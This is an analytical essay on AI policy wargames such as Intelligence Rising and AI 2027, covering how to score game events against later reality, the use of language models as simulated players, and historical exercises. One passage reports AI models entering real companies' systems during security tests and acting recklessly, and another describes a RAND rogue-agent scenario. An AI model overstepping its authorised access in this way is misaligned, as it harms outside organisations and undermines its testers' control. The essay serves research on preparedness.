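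GPT-4o played the participants, who worked alone, in groups of equals, or in groups where advisers spoke and a leader decided. The simulated results matched the human ones in all three experiments on individuals. For groups, the effect went in the same direction as in the human results in five of six comparisons. Chance alone would produce at least five matches 11% of the time, so the evidence from groups is encouraging but not strong. The human results were also published in 2022, before GPT-4o was released, so the model may have learned them from its training texts.

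Zhu and colleagues recommend using models to choose which experiments are worth running with people. They also found that adding a model's predictions to a human sample sometimes improved the estimate when the sample had too many people of one kind. Neither use requires the model to get the size of an effect right, but CSIS's proposal to replace scarce players with models often would.

### Games about AI itself

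Nearly all of these studies are about war or foreign policy. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced Snow Globe, includes an exercise on responding to an AI incident among its case studies. Epstein's test game has roles for a laboratory, a regulator, rival laboratories and the next generation of AI agents, but its players followed a script. Together, these studies provide very little evidence about how models would play a game like Intelligence Rising.

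Organisers could still use models to prepare games for people. They might have models play Intelligence Rising with ten different rule changes, such as a victory that all teams can share or turns that last one month instead of two years, and then test the two most promising changes with human teams. If models launched RTAI immediately even when they would lose nothing by waiting, the organisers would know that the models were not responding to the incentive under study.

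Models may also repeat stories from their training data. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier. A model that plays an American AI company could follow *AI 2027* in the same way. Because games with people had already informed that story, a familiar ending would reflect those earlier games and would not be new evidence about a race. League and Dawson suggest checking for such repetition by starting from a historical case and changing it step by step until the model stops following history. Organisers could do the same with a published AI scenario.

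The companies that appear in these games also train the models that would play them. A model may have learned how a careful laboratory behaves partly from its own developer. Organisers could check for this by rotating models from several developers among the teams playing the American company, the Chinese company and the two governments.

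## Scoring game events against what later happened

Intelligence Rising already existed as a free-form exercise in 2018, so AI games can now be compared with about eight years of real events. A fair comparison has to separately score a game's injects, moves, recurring patterns and background assumptions, such as how fast AI advances.

| What to score | Who produced it | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
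| Inject | The organisers | The invented event with what happened by a date set beforehand |
| Move | A player | The player's choice with the real actor's choice in a similar situation |
| Recurring pattern | Players, rules and facilitators together | How often it occurs in games with how often it occurs in reality |
| Background assumption | The designers | The assumed speed and order of advances with the actual ones |

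Real events can test a move only if the real actor faces a similar choice. Suppose a player running China blockades Taiwan after falling hopelessly behind in AI. If the real China never falls that far behind, the absence of a blockade isn't evidence against the player's move. Green and Armstrong's role plays avoided this problem because they copied disputes that had already happened.

Patterns are harder to test because history happens only once. Suppose one analyst expects a major cyberattack in 90% of AI races, because one occurred in 90% of games, and another expects it in 30%. If the real race includes such an attack, that favours the higher estimate by only three to one. Background assumptions are the easiest to check, since designers have to decide how fast AI advances and in what order, and both can be compared with the dates of real advances.

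### Why an inject is not a forecast

Organisers can include an event in a game without predicting it, just as a school can hold a fire drill without predicting a fire. They choose injects partly for what players can learn from them, and an unlikely event may teach the most. Suppose a ministry can rehearse either a power cut with a 50% chance of happening and a cost of $1 billion, or an attack with a 2% chance and a cost of $100 billion. The expected cost is $0.5 billion for the power cut and $2 billion for the attack, so the ministry has good reason to rehearse the attack while expecting it not to happen.

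Smith and colleagues wanted RAND's scenarios to stimulate thinking about how to respond to a crisis. They also describe each scenario as a signpost on a path to a future with transformative AI, which implies that the event is plausible. But "plausible" could mean a 1% chance or a 40% chance, and without a deadline, anyone who expects the event can always say that it is still to come. A game event becomes a forecast only if somebody gives it a probability and a date before the outcome is known.

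### Claiming credit afterwards

The most famous claim that wargames can anticipate real events comes from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. In 1960 he told students at the Naval War College that officers had played the war with Japan there so often that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". The magazine Sea History (2020) quotes the exception he made, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics", and points out that he was playing to his audience.

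Even if the remark were accurate, it would be weak evidence of foresight. If an event has a 3% chance of occurring in any one game, it has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in 100 games. A college that plays often enough will rehearse almost everything, including many things that never happen. Nimitz started from the real war and looked back for matches, so he left out all the game events that never happened in the war.

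An essay from the Hoover Institution treats the quotation as part of a myth. Soon after the First World War, the college's games replayed historical battles or pitted the American fleet against the British navy, which it never had to fight. The essay instead credits the games with producing a generation of officers who had thought about aircraft and submarines before they had to use them. Nimitz praised the college in another lecture on 2 December 1941, five days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. An officer who had played an air attack in a game would have found the idea familiar, but would not have known from the game that one was coming that Sunday.

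Crimson Contagion is a more recent case with a much better record. The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the four-day exercise in August 2019 with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals, and described it in its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of bird flu and carry it home, and the first American cases appear in Chicago. COVID-19 emerged in China four months after the exercise. HuffPost wrote of "eerie similarities" between the exercise and the real pandemic.

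However, HHS had not forecast a pandemic. Its report gives a 90% probability, but only that a pandemic already under way in the story will be very severe. The same fictional forecast gives 586,000 American deaths. The actual American death toll from COVID-19 was about 150,000 in August 2020 and eventually passed a million, so the forecast can look too high, exactly right or too low depending on the date used for comparison.

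Base rates matter too. The world had four influenza pandemics between 1918 and 2018, or about 4% a year, which gives an 18% chance of at least one in any five years. According to Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump*, biosecurity specialists and officials had held dozens of simulations and evaluations over two decades, so almost any pandemic would have begun soon after one of them. The diseases also varied, with two of the exercises in the article using smallpox, one an engineered virus, one influenza and one a coronavirus. The coronavirus exercise, Event 201, took place in October 2019 and looks the most prophetic, but its fictional virus came from Brazilian pig farms and killed 65 million people in 18 months.

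The best part of Crimson Contagion was what it showed about the government. HHS found that it had no way to assign tasks to other departments in a pandemic and too little money for a response, and that American factories could not make enough masks, syringes and vaccines. These findings held whether or not a pandemic came, because they described limits on authority, funding and manufacturing that already existed.

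The problems that the simulations missed were just as important. Kelly Wroblewski of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, who took part in Crimson Contagion, told Scientific American that simulations often overlooked laboratory testing. In February 2020, the first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) didn't work. HHS had praised the CDC for keeping the public informed during the exercise, but the CDC stopped giving press briefings in March 2020. None of the simulations had explored what would happen if the White House sidelined its own health agency. People who design exercises about how officials cooperate can easily assume that the officials' leaders want them to cooperate.

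### A procedure for scoring injects

Nobody appears to have published a systematic scoring of the injects in AI games. The procedure below is a proposal that borrows from how people grade written forecasts.

1. Collect every inject from the organisers' files, including the ones that nobody remembers.
2. Rewrite each inject as a claim with a deadline. "China steals an American model" could become "By 31 December 2028, the American government or the developer will announce that a group linked to China has copied the complete weights of one of the five most capable American models."
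3. Decide what evidence will count and how to treat partial matches.
4. For a new game, ask the organisers and some outside forecasters for a probability before anyone plays. For an old game it is too late, because anyone who supplies a probability now may know what happened.
5. Add an equal number of decoys, which are events that did not appear in the game but are equally specific and serious and have the same deadlines. For an old game, they can come from forecasts that other people published in the same year.
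6. Shuffle the claims and give them to at least two judges who don't know which are decoys. Have the judges repeat some of their verdicts later without seeing the earlier ones.
7. Ask a separate panel to list the most important AI events of the period before they see any injects, and count how many of them the game contained.
8. Publish all the claims, decoys and verdicts.

How partial matches are counted can change a success rate considerably. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions, has graded 69 of them as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses and 57% if they count as half a hit. Either rule is reasonable, but someone who chooses after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the better rate.

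Deadlines also keep unresolved predictions from making a score ambiguous. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It lists three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The essay is on track for three of the four predictions with a verdict, or three of all eight. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, and people scoring games could do the same.

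Judges need to give repeated verdicts because the same judge can answer the same question differently, as Epstein found with AI adjudicators. Epstein recommends publishing an account of how AI judges did their grading, which would be just as useful with human judges. Two judges who spend ten minutes on each of 40 claims need about 13 hours between them, so grading takes little time compared with running the games.

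Suppose the judges find that 6 of 20 injects came true, and so did 5 of 20 decoys. The organisers have done barely better than chance. If the 11 hits fell at random on the 40 claims, the injects would get at least six of them exactly half the time. With five decoy hits, the organisers would need about 12 inject hits to bring the probability of doing at least that well by luck below 3%. Ten times as much data with the same proportions wouldn't settle the question either. A result at least as good as 60 of 200 injects against 50 of 200 decoys would still occur by luck about one time in six.

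Decoys can mislead if their writer makes them too easy or too strange. Far-fetched decoys rarely come true, so they make the injects look better than they should. A decoy like "a company releases a new model" is almost certain to come true, so it makes the injects look worse. One safeguard is to ask outsiders to guess which claims came from the game. If they can tell, the decoys don't resemble the injects closely enough.

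Once the organisers have stated probabilities, judges can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.3 scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't.

Overconfidence worsens the score but doesn't affect a count of hits. If the organisers gave each of the 20 injects a 30% chance and six came true, their average score is 0.21. If they gave each one 80%, the same six hits worsen the average to 0.46. An outsider who knew nothing about the game and gave every inject 25%, the rate at which the decoys came true, would score 0.2125, only 0.0025 worse than organisers who said 30%.

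Games also produce chains of events, which are less likely than they feel. Suppose spies steal a model's weights (50%), the United States responds by blocking all chip exports to China (40% if the theft happens), and China then blockades Taiwan (30% if both happen). The whole story has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. If the theft and the export ban happen but the blockade doesn't, people will disagree about whether the story was wrong or two-thirds right. Judges can avoid this argument by scoring each step separately, which gives 0.25, 0.36 and 0.09. If the theft never happens, they should score only the theft, because nobody has learned what would have followed it.

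### Intelligence Rising's technology tree

The designers of Intelligence Rising later reported that their deliberately fast technology tree had proved more accurate than their own expectations.

This is a success for the tree, but it may count as only one. When AI progress is fast, many technologies arrive early together, so ten early arrivals are closer to one good guess about speed than to ten good forecasts. The designers also didn't choose the pace as a forecast, and another team that sped up its game to hold players' attention could have been badly wrong.

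The order of the advances provides a separate test. Ten technologies make 45 pairs, and guessing would put about half of them in the right order. A tree with 36 pairs in the right order would score 80%. Judges should leave out pairs that nobody could get wrong, such as a product and the research it depends on. They should also use a dated copy of the tree, since the designers have revised the game.

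The designers acknowledge that they missed the leading role of start-ups and the arrival of ChatGPT. In 2019 their company teams were Alphabet and Tencent. They had anticipated much of the technology, since the first level of the tree had a general language model and a product that continued a user's text. But they did not foresee that OpenAI, a far smaller company than Alphabet, would turn that technology into a hugely popular product. Counting successful predictions about technology would not reveal this failure, but a panel listing the biggest AI events of the period would surely include ChatGPT. The omission also affected what players learned, because someone who ran Alphabet in those games never had to decide what to do when an outsider released a product first.

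### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027*, a scenario that drew on its writers' own games, has been graded more openly than any AI game. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of those writers, estimated that real progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall, and they judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Six months later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to roughly 70–90%.

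The next table gives examples from both gradings.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | It rose to 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
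| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals | The lead was about 0–2 months |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | They were about seven months behind |
| China's leaders combine the country's AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |

The overall figure depends on which of two averaging methods is used, and Lifland and Kokotajlo published the results of both. Grouping similar predictions and then averaging the groups gave 58–66%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They reasonably preferred the grouped figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI systems can do. The choice makes a large difference to predicted dates. An event that the story places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would come in about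 May 2027 at 84% of the story's pace and in about April 2028 at 58%.

The rise from 65% to 70–90% is also hard to interpret, because the graders changed which predictions they counted. In August they removed old predictions, including the ones about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. If 15 predictions average 65%, for example, dropping five that average 45% raises the average to 75%, even though nothing in the world has changed. The removals could have raised or lowered the actual average, since the SWE-bench prediction had gone badly and most predictions about computing power had gone well. Dropping old predictions is reasonable when measuring how fast AI is moving now, but a record of how well the writers forecast should keep them.

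Scorers also have to choose between a forecast as published and a corrected version. The writers had published a graph of how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, but a mistake meant the line didn't match what their model predicted. Real progress was 66% as fast as the published line and 104% as fast as a corrected line based on a central version of the model's prediction. The published line is still the better test of what readers were told to expect, even though the corrected line is better for testing the model.

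Like *AI 2027*, a separate survey's respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench. The respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, whereas *AI 2027* came close on the leader's revenue, so its writers showed some skill. But the writers admit that some of their matches were easy. For instance, their account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

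The AI Futures Project graded its own work, but other people have reached similar conclusions. Forecasters at FutureSearch had expected slower progress and thought the story far-fetched, but a year later they found many of its details "scarily close to our reality". Their judgment carries some weight because it went against their earlier view. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes an independent website that sorts the predictions into six categories, from "Confirmed" to "Not Yet Testable", and lists the evidence beside each one. Its creator checks the verdicts against the project's own grading where possible, so agreement between the two is not fully independent evidence.

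A blind test of the rest of the story is still possible. Someone could extract its claims about 2027 now, mix them with equally detailed claims from forecasters who expect something different, and give the list to judges at the end of 2027.

So far, the story has predicted technology and money more accurately than people's behavior. Lifland and colleagues consider the passage in which China "wakes up" and puts its resources behind AI more of a miss, and they made their largest numerical error in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. Forecasters can extend trends to predict technology and revenue, but they have to anticipate the choices of China's leaders. Games are supposed to help with choices, so their moves and patterns are worth comparing more closely with real events.

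### Three hard cases from 2026

In each of the following cases, the result depends on how broadly the judge words the claim.

| Event or pattern in games | Broad claim that came true | Narrow claim that these events don't meet |
|---|---|---|
| China steals model weights | American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities | Somebody copies the weights |
| Rogue AI agents attack | AI agents break into real companies' systems without their developers intending it | Agents that nobody controls spread worldwide and attack infrastructure |
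| No team delays launching RTAI | A leading developer withholds its best model because of the danger, which seems to contradict the pattern | A developer with RTAI and close rivals delays launching it |

**Stolen weights and distillation.** In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice.

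A judge who accepts distillation as a match for the theft of weights would credit both Intelligence Rising and *AI 2027* with foresight. But for many years before anyone played these games, American officials had accused Chinese companies of taking technology, so a broad claim about copying was already likely to come true. A narrow claim about stolen weights is also more useful to a company deciding what to protect, because securing the weights doesn't stop distillation, which only requires using the product. Lifland and colleagues doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI are secure against today's AI agents, although they think the weights themselves may be better protected.

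Strictly, distillation doesn't confirm the theft of weights, but it fits a looser pattern from the games, in which the side that is behind looks for a shortcut by using the leader's work. Facilitators could add distillation as a cheap, deniable alternative to theft and see how many players still choose to steal the weights.

**Rogue agents and test escapes.** RAND ran the Robot Insurgency exercise in spring 2025 and set it 12 to 18 months later, so it covers roughly the last nine months of 2026. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

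A judge should count unauthorised entry by AI agents as a match with RAND's scenario and the loss of control over self-spreading agents as a miss. The agents in the scenario spread around the world, took over factories and had unknown goals, whereas the Claude models were trying to complete the tasks their testers had given them. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they had done. The main problem for RAND's players was guessing who was responsible, which governments did not have to do in the Claude case.

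The incidents are more useful as material for a new exercise. Officials could respond to a developer's report that its own model caused a break-in after being told it was in a simulation, and decide whether to stop similar tests at every other company. They could do this without believing that a robot insurgency is likely.

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising reported that no team with RTAI delayed its deployment because of imminent safety concerns. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with added safeguards. Anthropic had therefore kept its best model from most customers for about two months despite fierce competition.

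This doesn't refute the pattern, because Mythos Preview was not RTAI and a rival's launch would not have ended the race permanently. Restraint by a leading developer also wasn't new, since OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, before the first of the 43 games in the facilitators' review. A forecast that some developer would hold back a model for safety reasons should have started from that precedent.

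The comparison does expose a gap in Intelligence Rising, where a team that develops RTAI mainly decides whether to deploy it or wait. Anthropic could use Mythos Preview in its own work, then share it with defenders, and later sell a safeguarded version of similar ability. Lifland and colleagues date the internal deployment to 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If the game let teams deploy in stages, with a smaller benefit and a smaller risk at each stage, some players who would otherwise have launched might hold back. But a team could also gain a decisive lead from a system it never released, and its rivals might not find out until too late to respond.

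## What rehearsal does for the people and organisations that take part

A game can benefit its players even if the events it invents never happen. Organisers hope that players will understand AI better, institutions will gain useful contacts and plans, and people will respond better in a real crisis. A game can produce one of these benefits without the others. For example, a minister might leave convinced that AI is dangerous but still not know whom to call if a model escapes.

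| Claimed benefit | Evidence it needs | What exists for AI games |
|---|---|---|
| Better-informed beliefs | Surveys before, after and some months later, and a comparison group that spent the same time on something else | Facilitators' impressions and players' own accounts |
| Better working relations and plans | Contacts that people go on using, and plans that changed because of the exercise | Lists of plans that players wanted, and a few published documents |
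| Better performance in a crisis | Responses to real events by people who rehearsed and people who didn't | Apparently nothing |

### Changed minds

The first purpose that CSER lists for Intelligence Rising is to make RTAI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to students and to policy teams in governments and companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had the impression that players came to take rapid change seriously. But facilitators mostly see players in role, and someone playing a president has to take rapid change seriously because it is happening in the game. Some players report an effect themselves. Steven Adler wrote that playing the AI in one of the AI Futures Project's games had changed how he thought about AI risk, though players whose views didn't change have less reason to write about it.

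The review of 43 games relied on the facilitators' memories and forms, but surveys would be better evidence. CSER reports that its team surveys participants before and after games, and it promised publications "shortly", but the results appear to be still unpublished.

Even a large rise in players' estimates of AI risk between surveys taken before and after a game wouldn't show that playing the game caused it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the audience heard a talk and a two-sided conversation and asked questions, but didn't play a game. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. A four-hour game that raised players' estimates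 by 20 percentage points would have had no more effect than this event.

The average also depends on who attends. At Harvard, 60% of the people with little prior familiarity raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. With three such experts for every newcomer, equal numbers would have moved in each direction, and the average might have shown no effect. Many players of Intelligence Rising already work on AI, so the team would need to report results for newcomers and experts separately. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96% at Harvard, because almost everybody agreed beforehand. Agreement probably has little room to rise in games at effective altruism conferences either.

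A game can change players' beliefs without making them more accurate. Suppose a game persuades an official to raise their estimate of the probability of some AI advance by 2030 from 30% to 60%. If the advance happens, the official's Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.16, and if it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.09 to 0.36. A survey taken on the day of the game would record the same success in both cases. The team could learn more by asking players and a comparison group for forecasts with deadlines and checking them a few years later.

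### What studies of emergency exercises measure

Health agencies have rehearsed emergencies for much longer than anyone has rehearsed AI crises, but the usable evidence from their exercises is still thin. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a rapid review, covered 353 records from its own search and another 86 studies from a 2017 review by Skryabina and colleagues. Of these, 118 were read in full and 15 were included. Its aim was to find lessons for public health agencies, so the count leaves out some research on hospitals.

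One of the 15, *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007), describes 31 exercises that RAND researchers and a public health colleague ran with American state and local health departments between 2003 and 2006. The team drew its lessons from participants' self-evaluations, after-action reports and evaluation forms. These sources can show that two departments each expected the other to issue a warning, but not whether either department handled the next outbreak better, because all three describe only the exercise itself.

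Some researchers use tougher measures. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* summarises a study in which Syahirul Alim and colleagues tested participants' knowledge before and after training, scored their skills against a checklist during disaster drills, and interviewed them. They found that the programme had improved preparedness, but called for dedicated evaluation of both short-term and long-term training programmes. The checklist is the most convincing measure, because an observer records what people do. A tabletop exercise gives an observer less to score. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, a scoping review, describes tabletop exercises as a way to practise plans, roles and communication without the logistics of a full-scale drill. An ambulance crew can use one to agree on who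 will sort the wounded, but it won't show how quickly the crew can sort them.

Researchers seldom measure performance in real emergencies, partly because they are rare. Suppose rehearsal raises the share of mass casualty incidents that a hospital handles well from 50% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need about 90 incidents at hospitals that had rehearsed and 90 at hospitals that hadn't. If each hospital faces one incident every 20 years, a study of 100 hospitals would take about 36 years. Hospitals that choose to rehearse may be better run, so researchers would have to choose at random which hospitals rehearsed.

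Cybersecurity teams can get around this problem by staging realistic attacks. A company can hire testers to break into its network without warning the response staff, then time how long the staff take to notice. An AI company could do the same with a simulated theft of model weights. It would give half its response teams a tabletop exercise and the other half the same number of hours to read the emergency plan, then stage the theft for both groups six months later. This wouldn't show how the teams would behave with the power out and reporters calling, but it would be better evidence of how they would respond to a real crisis than a feedback form.

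### Companies and governments rehearse

Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, 9 October) that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately gaming out a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. They think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

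OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, but a spokesperson said the scenarios were "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Curi describes no opposing teams or turns, so some of this may be ordinary scenario planning.

The planners assume that Democrats will gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down. They also expect obstacles to a shutdown, because many members of Congress know little about AI, the economy depends heavily on data centre construction, and nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded. Although the companies look for worst cases, they prepare mainly by educating members of Congress. Executives think regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws that leaders will turn to later.

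A company could therefore consider its rehearsal a success if Congress passed a law it liked, even if the power stayed off just as long. Preparing for the political response is legitimate, and lawmakers in a hurry may benefit from a well-considered proposal. But if only the companies have rehearsed, theirs may be the only detailed proposal available. Congress could hold its own exercise on the bill to require a kill switch for advanced AI. The bill has support from both parties and some of the industry, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems, and RAND's groups had trouble deciding which machines to shut down first. Members could find out in an afternoon which systems the bill is meant to cover and who would order a shutdown.

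Governments have run exercises too. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents, and in January 2025 it published a playbook, developed with their help, for voluntarily sharing information about such incidents. The playbook is better evidence of a benefit than a list of plans that players would like to have, such as the ones RAND's groups produced. But the agency might have written it anyway, and it is useful only if people follow it. Investigators looking at the break-ins by AI models during tests in the summer of 2026 could ask whether the companies used the playbook, and whether the people who had attended the exercises knew whom to call.

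Contacts are also lost as people change jobs. Thirteen players who have never met form 78 pairs. If 30% of them left their posts each year (an invented figure), both members would still be in post after two years in only about 19 of those pairs, or 24%. An institution that values an exercise for its contacts needs to repeat it, or at least record which office to call rather than which person.

### Two Cold War games

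In the 1960s the Pentagon played a series of games, code-named SIGMA, about the war in Vietnam. Each took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run, according to Schneider and Ganz (2024) in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*. The scenarios, rules and players changed between 1962 and 1967, but the American team repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into submission. In 1962 the opposing team explained that "our objective was to win even though it might take years".

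One of the games, SIGMA I-64, ran from 6 to 9 April 1964. According to the archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report*, it had three teams of about 15 players, and the umpires used their own judgement instead of fixed rules. The players were mostly middle-ranking officers and officials. Ford, a CIA officer at the time, recalls in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that the game ended without a decision, with North Vietnam heavily bombed but still increasing the pressure on the South. The Americans could widen the war and risk bringing in China, or start to withdraw and lose prestige.

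General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, came to the discussion on the last day and furiously charged that somebody had rigged the game. The war later proved the game right about bombing, but the charge was hard to refute at the time. Under free adjudication, the result depended partly on the umpires' view of how much bombing North Vietnam could endure, so the bombing could have failed in the game because of the umpires' assumptions. Two CIA officers who had taken part complained of the opposite bias. They wrote to their director, John McCone, that players had too easily assumed that attacks on the North would cripple the Viet Cong, who drew most of their strength from the South.

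The games changed some minds. Schneider and Ganz report that McCone and George Ball, a senior State Department official, both recorded losing confidence in bombing. Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air strikes after "a recently played war game that demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". But Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to President Johnson. McNamara thought the games put too much weight on human emotions and too little on rational calculations of damage. Ford concluded that SIGMA I-64 had apparently had no effect on planning. By March 1965 the United States had committed itself to sustained military action against North Vietnam.

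The game format probably wasn't why SIGMA I-64 failed to change policy. A few weeks before the game, a group of intelligence officers under Robert Johnson of the State Department had finished a written study of the same question and reached much the same answer. Ford describes the study's impact as "nil". Policymakers were already committed to bombing, and neither the study nor the game changed their minds. Part of the study later reached Ball and helped to confirm his doubts, so the games don't fully account for those doubts. Intelligence officers also played in SIGMA I-64, so the game and the study weren't fully independent.

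The Hoover Institution adds that the SIGMA games correctly predicted the dates on which the United States would begin its bombing campaign and land Marines at Da Nang. These predictions are less impressive than they sound, because the president had ordered planning before SIGMA I-64 so that forces could begin strikes at 30 days' notice, and officials who knew the plans could give a game a realistic timetable. The games also predicted that the plans would fail, which was a more valuable forecast.

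Secrecy can't fully explain why leaders ignore such warnings. Schneider and Ganz compare SIGMA with recent games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, whose results newspapers and television have covered widely. These games showed that a war would use up American munitions quickly, but Schneider and Ganz wrote that, as of September 2024, the United States had not increased its stocks.

Proud Prophet, by contrast, has a reputation for changing policy. In this secret game in June 1983, American officers and officials fought an imaginary war with the Soviet Union that ended in a catastrophic nuclear exchange. The political scientist Paul Bracken and others credit the game with persuading the Reagan administration to abandon some of its riskier ideas about fighting a nuclear war.

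The timing makes this hard to establish. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes Reagan as one of the most nuclear-averse presidents of the Cold War, and dates his first full briefing on the war plans to 26 February 1982, 16 months before Proud Prophet. The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* points to two later influences: Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that the Soviet Union almost mistook for a real attack, and a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war. The Week puts Reagan's first briefing at about the same time as Able Archer, which would make it later than Proud Prophet, but the Archive's date is more reliable because it comes with a declassified outline of the briefing.

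These explanations are compatible, since the game may have influenced the Pentagon's planners while the film influenced the president. Dated drafts of the war plans could help to separate them, because a change made between June and November 1983 could not have come from Able Archer. A memo citing the game as the reason for a change would be stronger evidence. Without such documents, Proud Prophet's influence is plausible but unproven.

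Even if the game did change policy, that wouldn't make it accurate. The nuclear war it portrayed never happened, so nobody can compare the game with events. The warnings about bombing from the SIGMA games were right but had little effect. An AI company or a government therefore can't judge a game's forecasts by whether the game impressed ministers.

### How a rehearsal can mislead

**False confidence.** Several studies of health exercises count greater self-confidence as a benefit, but it can do harm if it grows faster than ability. Suppose a company's response team believes it could cut off a rogue model in four hours but would actually need six. After an exercise, it believes it would need one hour but would actually need five. The team is an hour faster, but its estimate is now off by four hours instead of two, and a government that relies on the estimate is worse off.

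Organisers can reply that a good exercise usually exposes weaknesses, as Crimson Contagion and RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise did, but this holds only if the players can fail. An exercise in which every team finishes the agenda and receives a certificate is more likely to cause the problem than to fix it.

Rehearsal can prepare people for the wrong crisis. The companies in Curi's report expect a cyberattack, so their staff may look for one first when something else has gone wrong. Suppose rehearsing a cyberattack shortens the response to a real one by 30%, but lengthens the response to any other crisis by 20% because people start with the wrong diagnosis. The rehearsal then saves time on average only if the next crisis has more than a 40% chance of being a cyberattack. RAND reduces this risk by varying its scenarios. A list of working phone numbers is useful in any crisis. Organisers can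 also leave the cause of the crisis open at the start, so that players practise working out what has happened before they use a plan.

Some projects that are presented as exploration also aim to persuade. The player briefing for Intelligence Rising calls the game a "sandbox for exploring futures", but CSER's first stated purpose for it is to make RTAI and its risks feel more plausible. Players who have read only the briefing may not realise that the designers want to move their beliefs in one direction. Similarly, in its fundraising appeal for the documentary about AI wargaming, Creative Visions calls the film a rehearsal and "not a warning about AI", but expects the screenings to "motivate governments to act".

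In defence of Intelligence Rising, CSER states its purpose openly on its website, and the game's designers admitted the bias towards fast progress in their debriefs. They can also argue that AI has since advanced quickly, so players learn something true from a game that makes rapid change feel plausible. But the debrief comes after players have spent hours in a world where AI progresses quickly, and an equally vivid game could make a false assumption feel just as plausible.

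Researchers could test how much the game itself changes players' beliefs by having half the groups play with the usual technology tree and half with one in which AI advances slowly and RTAI never arrives. Everyone would forecast real AI progress before and after playing. If players expected faster progress after the usual game and slower progress after the slow one, they would have learned the designers' assumptions and not much about AI.

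Organisers could easily tell players the game's purpose in the first five minutes. This might make the game somewhat less persuasive, but it would protect the findings from the kind of attack LeMay made on SIGMA. An official who dislikes a game's result will look for signs that the organisers wanted it, and a stated purpose and a published record of the rulings would at least let other people check for them.
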